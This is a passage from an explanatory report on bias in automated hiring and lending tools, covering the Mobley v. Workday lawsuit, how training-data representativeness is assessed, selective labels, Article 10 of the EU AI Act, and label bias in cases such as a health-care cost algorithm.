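Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every application failed. One rejection allegedly came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which he takes as a sign that the decision was automated.

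Plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that the platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If 100 applications each had that chance independently, the probability of getting no offers would be about 1 in 2,700. But Mobley's chances were not independent, because he had the same background each time, and some jobs are much harder to get than others. A long run of rejections suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause was biased software.

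In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it part of their traditional role of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview.

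In its order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, because they do not know what the tool does. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, it appears that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

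#### The age claim

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over since September 2020 whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend. They qualify only if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this approval a "low bar". The approval only allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants.

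The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) discusses two tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advertisement with those on a CV and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that the other, Workday Assessment Connector, learns which applicants an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them, much as Amazon's tool learned from past CVs. Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

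Workday also argued that it could not tell which applicants were over 40. Lin replied that graduation year or work experience would often be available as a proxy for age. These details could help the court identify older applicants, and they might also let a model disadvantage them.

Courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

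#### The June 2026 ruling on health proxies

One of the other plaintiffs, who has asthma and has survived cancer, claims that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, then screen people out because of it. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives employment gaps as an example of such a proxy.

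Lin refused to dismiss this claim on 22 June 2026, but she did not find that the tools work this way. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that her reason was procedural. An earlier order had let the plaintiff improve her disability claim, and the new allegations were within that order's scope.

The ruling also allowed claims under California's discrimination law by people living outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a claim about bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits. Using only qualifications does not rule out proxies, since a degree from Morehouse, a historically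 Black college, can also indicate an applicant's race.

#### The dispute over group claims

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes both filings.

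The filings list three challenged features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers reject applicants, and that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately.

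Lin had already rejected a version of this argument in a preliminary ruling in 2025. She said Workday would not be liable if its software merely applied criteria the employer had chosen, like a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age. But the collective covers only people whom Workday's own AI assessed, and a shared system can have a measurable overall effect even if the effect varies between employers. She must now examine the evidence more strictly.

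Workday has a stronger argument if the three features work differently. A disparity in Candidate Skills Match scores would not show whether Fetch has one too, so one answer might not apply to everyone in the group. The plaintiffs could still compare a single feature's scores across age groups, even though employers use those scores differently. This would show whether older applicants started at a disadvantage, though it would not prove that the scores caused rejections.

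There appears to be little evidence for such a comparison so far. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at any employer, so these accounts cannot show whether the features made failure more likely for older applicants. To find out, researchers would need to compare rejection rates by age at both sets of employers, for similar jobs and similarly qualified people.

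Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

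## How the representativeness of training data is assessed

Whether training data are representative depends on what the word means and on which people the data should represent. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, for example, learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The CVs may have closely matched Amazon's applicants for technical jobs, if most of those applicants were also men, even though the data seem unrepresentative.

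### Proportions, coverage and enough cases

In the 1890s the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying part of a population instead of all of it and described the result as an "approximate miniature" of the whole. In this sense, a dataset is representative if each group makes up the same share of it as of the population. As Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, no sample can match a population on every characteristic and combination of characteristics at once, so somebody has to choose which ones matter.

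A dataset can also be representative because it covers every relevant kind of person, regardless of their proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare this to Noah's Ark. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference and found that 61% appealed to coverage and only 14% to matching proportions. Ten papers claimed their data were representative without giving a reason.

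For decisions about individuals, the most useful definition of representative training data is data with enough good cases from each group for reliable prediction. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes representativeness as a dataset's ability to support an accurate model for the target population.

These meanings conflict when a group is small. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans, of which 200 (2%) went to members of a minority that makes up 2% of applicants. The minority is present in the right proportion, but if 5% of borrowers default, the file contains only 10 minority defaulters, too few to show what predicts default in that group. Adding 1,800 loans to minority borrowers would raise that number to about 100, but the minority would then make up 17% of the file and no longer match its share of applicants.

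Survey statisticians deal with this by sampling groups at different known rates and then weighting the answers. In the lender's enlarged file, each minority loan would count as a tenth of a loan when the lender calculated an overall default rate. Using the same weights to train the model would largely undo the benefit, because the minority would again have little influence on the formula. The extra loans must also have the minority's usual default rate. If the lender added only defaulters, the model would greatly overestimate the minority's risk.

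Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off with census records of 195,665 working Californians. They trained one income model on a proportional sample of about 31,000 people and another on a sample of the same size that favoured unusual people over common types. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the records, so the proportional sample included about 280 of them.

The coverage model's error was 5% higher than the proportional model's for Californians overall, but a measure of how differently it treated White and Native American people with the same income was about 40% lower. Outside California, the coverage model was more accurate on average and in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). A proportional sample therefore suits a lender whose future applicants will resemble its past ones, while a coverage sample offers some protection when a system moves to a new market.

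### Training data equity

Training data equity means that the data allow a model to be about as reliable for one group as for another. This is different from having equal numbers from each group.

A lender might have 5,000 loans from each of two groups, but accurate incomes for group A and rough guesses for group B. The model will learn less about B despite the equal numbers. It may also need more records from B than from A if B's members have more varied circumstances or shorter credit histories.

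Unequal numbers can be harmless when the same facts predict repayment in the same way in both groups, because a model can then learn much of what it needs about B from A's records. Ceccon and colleagues found that low numbers in training data lead to discrimination less often than researchers usually assume. The lender still needs enough members of B in its test data to check whether the model works for them.

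### Assessing a dataset step by step

An assessment starts by defining the group of people the system will be used to evaluate. For a loan model, this is everyone who will apply for the product in the places and through the channels where the lender offers it, rather than the lender's existing customers. Similarly, an employer that plans to use a screening tool nationwide should not assume that past applicants to its head office represent applicants across the country.

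The assessor needs a reference population whose make-up is known. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A lender's log of recent applications is usually the closest match, but it omits people the lender has discouraged from applying. Census figures include those people, but also many who would never apply. An employer hiring nurses might use the qualified workforce in its area.

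Comparing the shares of each group comes next. The comparison should include combinations, as this invented example shows.

| | Share of applicants | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 35% | 47% |
| Women aged 50 or over | 15% | 3% |
| Men under 50 | 35% | 23% |
| Men aged 50 or over | 15% | 27% |

Women make up half of both columns and people aged 50 or over make up 30% of both, so separate checks on sex and age would reveal no problem. But women aged 50 or over have only a fifth of the share they should have.

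Assessors cannot check every combination of demographic characteristics, because there are too many combinations and some contain too few people. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided their sample by two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands, which made 54 cells. The roughly 280 Native Americans in the sample were split across six of these cells, an average of fewer than 50 people per cell. Assessors therefore have to decide in advance which combinations matter most, perhaps based on earlier complaints, and merge some of the others.

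The quality of the records can differ between groups even when each group's share of the data matches its share of the population. Suppose income is missing for 2% of group A's records and 20% of group B's, and the developer fills each gap with the overall median. A fifth of group B's records will have the same invented income, and income will appear less informative for group B than it really is. Counting missing values separately for each group would reveal the problem.

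Differences in measurement are harder to spot. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes the public files of LendingClub, a US online lender. The files give a single credit score for each rejected applicant but a range for each borrower, so the analysis had to use the midpoint of the range. The loan amount recorded for rejected applicants is the sum they requested, but for borrowers it may be a lower sum set by the credit department. If a lender rejects one group more often than another, differences like these will affect the groups unequally.

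The assessor should then count favourable and unfavourable outcomes in each group, because the number of cases with the rarer outcome limits what the data can show. At a default rate of 5%, for example, a thousand loans to members of B include only 50 defaults.

Finally, the assessor estimates the model's errors for each group, along with their uncertainty. Suppose the test data contain 50 defaulters from B, and the model wrongly rated 20% of them as good risks. For a miss rate p measured on n defaulters, the approximate 95% margin is:

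1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.11

The true miss rate for B could plausibly be between 9% and 31%. If the model missed 12% of 1,000 defaulters from A, the measured gap would be 8 percentage points, but the real gap could be anywhere from 3 points in B's favour to 19 points against it. The lender has too little data to tell whether the model works equally well for both groups.

Reducing B's margin of error to 3 percentage points would take about 680 defaulters, or 13,700 loans to members of B. If B receives a fifth of all loans, a proportional test set would need about 68,000 loans. Sampling more heavily from B would require far fewer.

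The formula accounts only for chance variation in which defaulters ended up in the test data. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) stresses that the test data must also represent the people the organization will use the model on. Most lenders' test data do not meet this requirement, and adding more records of the same kind would not fix the problem.

### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

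A lender's records show repayment only for the people it approved, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. In the data that *Hidden Tails* analyses, LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans. For the other 86%, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the same problem arises in hiring and school admissions. An employer finds out how well its recruits perform, but not how the people it turned away would have done.

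Approved applicants are the ones an earlier model or loan officer considered safest, so a new model tested only on them will look better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, using simulated applicants whose outcomes they knew. Testing on previously approved applicants suggested that 1.4% of the people the model approved would default, but among new applicants, 21% of those it approved defaulted.

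Selective labels can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 200 members of group B apply and 150 of them would repay. The old model approved 60, of whom 54 repaid, and a new model would approve 50 of those 54. Measured on those 54, the new model's true positive rate is 93%. But if it would approve only 20 of the 96 good borrowers whom the old model rejected, the real rate is 70 out of 150, or 47%. Selection rates do not have this problem because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a lender can calculate them without knowing anyone's outcome.

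#### What each remedy assumes

Lenders have tried for decades to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. If a lender based its decisions only on facts in the training file, approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts should repay at the same rate. The approved applicants can then stand in for the rejected ones, as long as the lender approved some people of each kind. This fails when staff act on information outside the file, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt, and lenders often cannot tell from the data whether that happened.

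Kozodoi and colleagues had an unusual chance to test each remedy on a fair sample of applicants, because Monedo, an online lender where three of the five authors worked, had approved some loans at random. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than good borrowers. The last column shows the share of defaulters among approved applicants, averaged over approval rates of 20% to 40%.

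| Treatment of rejected applicants | What it assumes | AUC | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | They would repay like approved applicants with the same recorded facts | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them using a model trained on approved applicants | That model is also right about rejected applicants | 0.803 | 24.6% |
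| Parcelling: assign a chosen default rate to each score band | The analyst knows how much riskier they are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting: give more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | Decisions used only recorded facts, and the lender approved some similar people | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman model: predict approval and default together | Unrecorded influences on both follow a normal distribution | 0.803 | 23.8% |
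| Bias-aware self-learning: label only selected rejected applicants | The guesses are mostly right for those selected | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the remedies were barely better than ignoring the rejected applicants, and labelling them all as defaulters was much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, self-learning, did best, but they still describe the potential of reject inference as modest. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some specialists attribute any benefit to chance.

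The best method also depends on how the lender makes decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which suits methods that rely on recorded facts. In simulations, the Heckman model performed better than self-learning once humans had changed more than a fifth of the decisions.

Another approach requires a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable shadow variable in either of two credit datasets. This is unsurprising, since a lender that wants to predict repayment will use any fact that helps.

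Kozodoi and colleagues had more success in estimating how well a model would perform. Their method gives each rejected applicant a probability of default, perhaps from the lender's current model, then simulates outcomes many times and averages the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. The method assumes that the probabilities are roughly right, although in simulations using even poor ones was better than ignoring rejected applicants. It is less safe for comparing groups, because if the probabilities come from a model that exaggerates the risk of lending to B, the simulated outcomes will exaggerate it too, and a test based on them could miss the error.

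#### Lending to some rejected applicants

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the model would reject and record their outcomes. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Improvement* that this needs no statistical assumptions. In their experiments on three real datasets, approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how badly missing outcomes had distorted the model, at almost no cost. Ordinary accuracy scores were better without these approvals, which suggests that a lender guided by those scores would never discover the problem.

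A sample large enough to diagnose the model overall may still be too small to compare groups. If a lender would normally reject 1,000 members of group B but lends to 3% of them anyway, it learns about only 30 people. It could run the experiment for longer to gather more data, but some of the extra borrowers will default, which harms them as well as the lender.

### When the training data are secret

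An employer that rents a screening tool usually cannot inspect its training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that checking whether training data represent a customer group requires either all the data or a large enough random sample. Existing disclosure rules do not require developers to provide either.

Training data is harder to assess for language models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a checklist for judging whether these summaries are clear, correct and consistent. But even an accurate list of data sources does not show how well the text covers the careers of older women. It is also unclear what population a collection of internet text should represent. The buyer can learn more from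 the vendor's documentation and by running its own tests.

#### Documentation

The best-known template for documenting datasets is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. Dataset creators use it to record why they made the dataset, whether it is a sample from a larger set, how they chose the sample, and how they checked that it was representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose adding questions about what kind of representativeness the creators wanted.

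A completed documentation form may not be informative. One datasheet examined in a review described a set of Wikipedia passages as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", without evidence. Ceccon and colleagues observe that most documentation templates call for descriptions and few call for measurements. They propose a "data bias profile" containing numerical tests for low representation, faulty labels and proxies.

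A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for details such as where and when it collected the records, how many people from each group they cover, how many people in each group had each outcome, how much information is missing for each group, and the error rate for each group with its margin of error. If the vendor has none of this information, it probably has not checked whether the tool works for each group.

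#### Tests on local data

A vendor's figures, even good ones, describe other organizations' applicants. A buyer can run the tool on its own past applications, without acting on the results, and compare selection rates and errors between groups. The buyer should use applications that the vendor has never had, because a model may do unusually well on records it was trained on.

The buyer's own records have selective labels too. An employer could avoid this by asking trained assessors to rate a random sample of all its past applications, including rejected ones, with names and other obvious signs of group membership removed. The ratings may reflect the assessors' prejudices, but the sample is drawn from everyone who applied. Paired tests, which change one detail on a CV, need no outcome data and can be run before the employer has received any applications.

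Local tests can show that a tool works badly for a group, but not whether the training data are the cause. This often matters little to a buyer deciding whether to use the tool, because only the vendor can fix the data, and the buyer can refuse to deploy the tool until the vendor does.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act legally requires some of these checks for high-risk systems, including those used to select job applicants and assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting where it will be used.

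This wording does not specify which meaning of "representative" applies, but it fits the third best. It requires neither a quota nor equal numbers. A proportional dataset with 10 defaulters from a minority might still fall short, because it could not support reliable predictions about that group. The article allows developers to meet the standard by combining datasets, so they could add minority records from another source.

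Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. They should pay special attention if a system's outputs influence its future inputs, for example when a lender trains each model on the people its last model approved. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's recital 67, which says that the quality requirements extend to labels. Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not themselves create duties.

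*It's complicated* (2025) notes that Article 10's bias provisions concern the data that go into a system, not the decisions that come out. A developer could therefore improve its data as required and still produce a system with large disparities.

The word "sufficiently" also leaves much to judgement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess legal compliance, legal experts rated the documentation of sample AI systems. One expert thought a system unlikely to comply, partly because its developer had used some places to represent others known to be different. The expert still did not give it the lowest score, because Article 10 has "few brightline requirements".

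European standards are supposed to provide more detail. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) describes two drafts from the working group he convenes at the European standards bodies. One covers the management of datasets from planning to retirement, including the independence of test data. The other covers how to assess and reduce bias, and at that stage the drafters were still asking for help with the section on measures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, acknowledges that delays in preparing standards have made compliance harder than expected. It also moved the rules on using sensitive data to test for bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

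The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that systems on the EU market before the new date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them after it, and that systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 without ever having to show under Article 10 that its training data were representative.

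## Which faults in training data lead to unequal outcomes

A lender can have plenty of records on every group and still train a model that disadvantages one of them if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Experiments suggest that wrong outcome labels often do more damage than missing people and are harder to notice, though discussions of biased data tend to focus on who is missing.

### Label bias and poor stand-ins for the outcome

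Label bias means that labels are systematically wrong to the disadvantage of one group. Suppose a lender's file lists 20% of the loans that members of group B repaid as defaults, perhaps because a collection agency in their area keeps poor records. Group A's records are correct. If Z = 1 means that a borrower really repaid, Y = 1 means that the file lists the loan as repaid, and f is the share of B's repaid loans with the wrong label, then for group B:

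P(Y = 1 | X = x) = (1 − f) × P(Z = 1 | X = x)

Members of B who repay at 90% therefore appear to repay at 72%. If the lender requires 80%, a model that can identify members of B will refuse them. A test on the same records would not reveal the error, because the model's prediction matches the recorded rate of 72%.

A related error is to choose an outcome that is recorded correctly but is a poor stand-in for the one that matters. Some writers also call this "label bias". *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines the term as using a biased stand-in instead of the ideal target. The two errors need different remedies, because correcting the file, as the lender needs to do, does not help when the file is accurate but records the wrong outcome.

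### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of a poor proxy comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial models to rank patients by expected needs. By industry estimates, such models covered about 200 million Americans a year when *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

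The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Although the model did not use race, Black patients at the top-3% cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

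The cause was the label the model was trained to predict, which was each patient's cost in the following year. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so any model that predicted cost accurately would have underestimated how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations for the gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

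A simulation estimated the effect by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance. A more realistic test trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels.

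| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Even the illness label may understate Black patients' needs, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

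The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Keeping the same inputs and training method but using a new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

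### "Was hired" and "was rated highly" as labels

Employers face a similar choice of label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring models predict recruiters' decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that racial and gender bias affects both. Whether someone was hired is a convenient label because it is known for every past applicant, but it records the recruiter's decision and doesn't measure how well the person would have worked.

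Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups would do a job well. Recruiters hired 40% of the good applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B, and nobody else. A model that predicts "was hired" perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% for both groups when the employer tests it against that label. Measured against who would do the job well, its true positive rates are 40% for group A and 20% for group B.

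The label "was rated highly" is closer to what the employer wants to know, but only people who were hired have ratings, and a prejudiced supervisor may rate good work too low. If members of group B had to be better than members of group A to get hired, their average rating should be higher, so equal averages may be a sign of bias.

More objective labels also have problems. Sales figures depend on which customers a manager assigns to each employee, and whether a new recruit stays for a year depends partly on how colleagues treat them. An employer could copy the health experiment by training a model on each of several labels and comparing the shortlists. If the share of women on the shortlist changes a lot from one label to another, the employer needs a better reason than convenience for choosing a label.

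### Removing a group compared with corrupting its labels

The health case shows that a bad label can do great harm, but not how that harm compares with the harm of leaving people out of the data. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two by deliberately damaging datasets. They made eight comparisons between groups, using five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, one of which provided two comparisons. In one experiment they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, and in another they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones.

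They damaged only the records used to train and tune the models, not the test records, and repeated each experiment ten times. The main measure was the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. For the medical images, "favourable" means the patient has the condition, because a missed diagnosis does harm.

The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. The last column shows how well the other inputs predict group membership.

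| Data and disadvantaged group | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income): women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income): unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending): Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (violent crime): communities classed as non-White | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
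| Folktables (employment): non-White people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German (credit): people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays): women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions): people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, both involving women. In the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census, removing 80% of the women from the training data raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.09, and removing all of them raised it to 0.21.

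Only 11% of the women in this dataset earned more than $50,000, the favourable outcome. Changing the labels of one in five of these women had the same effect as removing every woman from the training data, but altered only about 0.7% of all the training records.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested the two faults together. When 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels were wrong, the group often did slightly better if the training data left it out completely. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving any group out but a good reason to check labels before collecting more records of the same kind.

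### Why proxies make wrong labels more harmful

Wrong labels did the most harm where the other inputs predicted group membership with an AUC above 0.9. In Compas and Folktables, the two datasets where the AUC was below 0.7, even changing every favourable label had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

The lending example explains this pattern. Everyone really repays at 90%, but group B's records show 72%. If the inputs reveal who belongs to B, the model predicts 90% for A and 72% for B, and a lender that requires 80% refuses all of B. If they reveal nothing about group membership and B makes up a fifth of borrowers, the model predicts the average for everybody:

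0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 72% = 86.4%

The lender then approves both groups. The wrong labels still make the model underestimate applicants, but the error is spread across both groups. The Folktables results fit this explanation, since the true positive rate of the advantaged group also fell when the other group's labels were changed.

Eight comparisons across very different datasets are not enough to establish this. But as Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the Adult data one by one, wrong labels affected the gap less and less. Removing proxies may therefore help a lender that suspects its labels are wrong but cannot correct them, though it also removes any legitimate predictive information those inputs carry.

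### Whether underrepresentation is overemphasized

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that algorithmic fairness researchers overemphasize underrepresentation in training data. Their results support this for the datasets they used, but the experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the general claim.

The researchers call their test sets "unbiased" only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data, so any bias in the original labels is treated as correct. The Compas labels, for example, depend on whom the police catch, and police tend to watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If a group's original labels are biased, training without that group could make a model fairer in reality but less fair on the test, or the reverse. This matters less for the experiment on labels, because the researchers knew which labels they had changed.

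The experiment also tested only the effect of removing patients. Dark-skinned patients made up just 14% of the skin photographs to begin with, and the gap was already 0.09. Removing them all raised it to 0.11, but this does not show how large the gap would have been if half of the photographs had been of dark skin.

Some of the tests were too small to detect a moderate effect. The German file has 1,000 loan applications, so a test set of one tenth contains about 19 people aged 25 or under, of whom about 11 are good risks. In the German tests, the gap's standard deviation across runs was 0.13, nearly twice the average gap. The German file is also about 50 years old, and the Adult data are over 30. Lenders today have different applicants and far more inputs.

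The experiment also does not show how often real labels are as wrong as the altered ones. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that developers with few good records from a minority use those records for testing, where they can reveal a problem, before using them for training.

### When coverage matters

Leaving a group out of the training data should do little harm if the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for everyone and the remaining records include people with similar inputs. It does more harm if the relationship differs. Suppose that 70% of people in group A who recently changed jobs repay their loans, compared with 90% of the rest of the group. In group B, many people do seasonal work and change jobs routinely, and 90% repay whether or not they changed jobs recently. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment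 and trains its model only on group A will refuse everyone in group B who recently changed jobs.

Adding records from B may not solve this. If B makes up a fifth of the people who changed jobs, the average repayment rate for everyone who changed jobs is 74%, and the lender still refuses them all. If B makes up three fifths, the average is 82%, and the lender approves them all, including the members of A, who repay at 70%. The model needs an input that separates the two situations, such as whether the work is seasonal, and enough seasonal workers in the data to learn from it.

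Having too few examples of some groups is more likely to cause errors in models that use images or sound than in models that use a short list of financial facts, because the former must learn from examples what a face can look like or how a word can sound. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The highest error rate among the three programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Kusner and Loftus (2020) wrote in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that face software that fails on Black people had probably learned mostly from White faces.

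The companies were apparently able to fix much of the problem. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. But the companies kept their training data secret, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from adding photographs.

Speech recognition had a similar gap. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that systems from five large US companies got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Newer systems have since replaced these, but the problem could recur wherever an employer transcribes interviews with software trained on few examples of some applicants' accents or dialects.

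The evidence from medical images is mixed. Removing all women from the chest X-rays raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, as one would expect if men's X-rays are an imperfect guide to women's. But the gap was 0.04 with 20% of the women removed and 0.03 with 80% removed, so it did not grow steadily as more women were removed.

### Sparse credit files

Sometimes the training data has enough members of a group and labels them correctly, but the inputs contain less information about them than about other people. Credit files are the main example. Lenders have much less evidence about someone who has had one credit card for a year than about someone with twenty years of loans.

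Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and demographics. For rejected mortgage applicants, they checked repayment of other debts, such as car loans. The AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the model. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the disadvantaged groups more weight made much difference. Differences in credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), people with thin files and one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess.

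Noise can cause unequal approvals even when a score is right on average. Suppose that creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among people with thick files and among people with thin ones, and that each score s is a person's true creditworthiness plus random error. If errors and creditworthiness both follow normal distributions, the lender's best estimate is:

estimate = s / (1 + v²)

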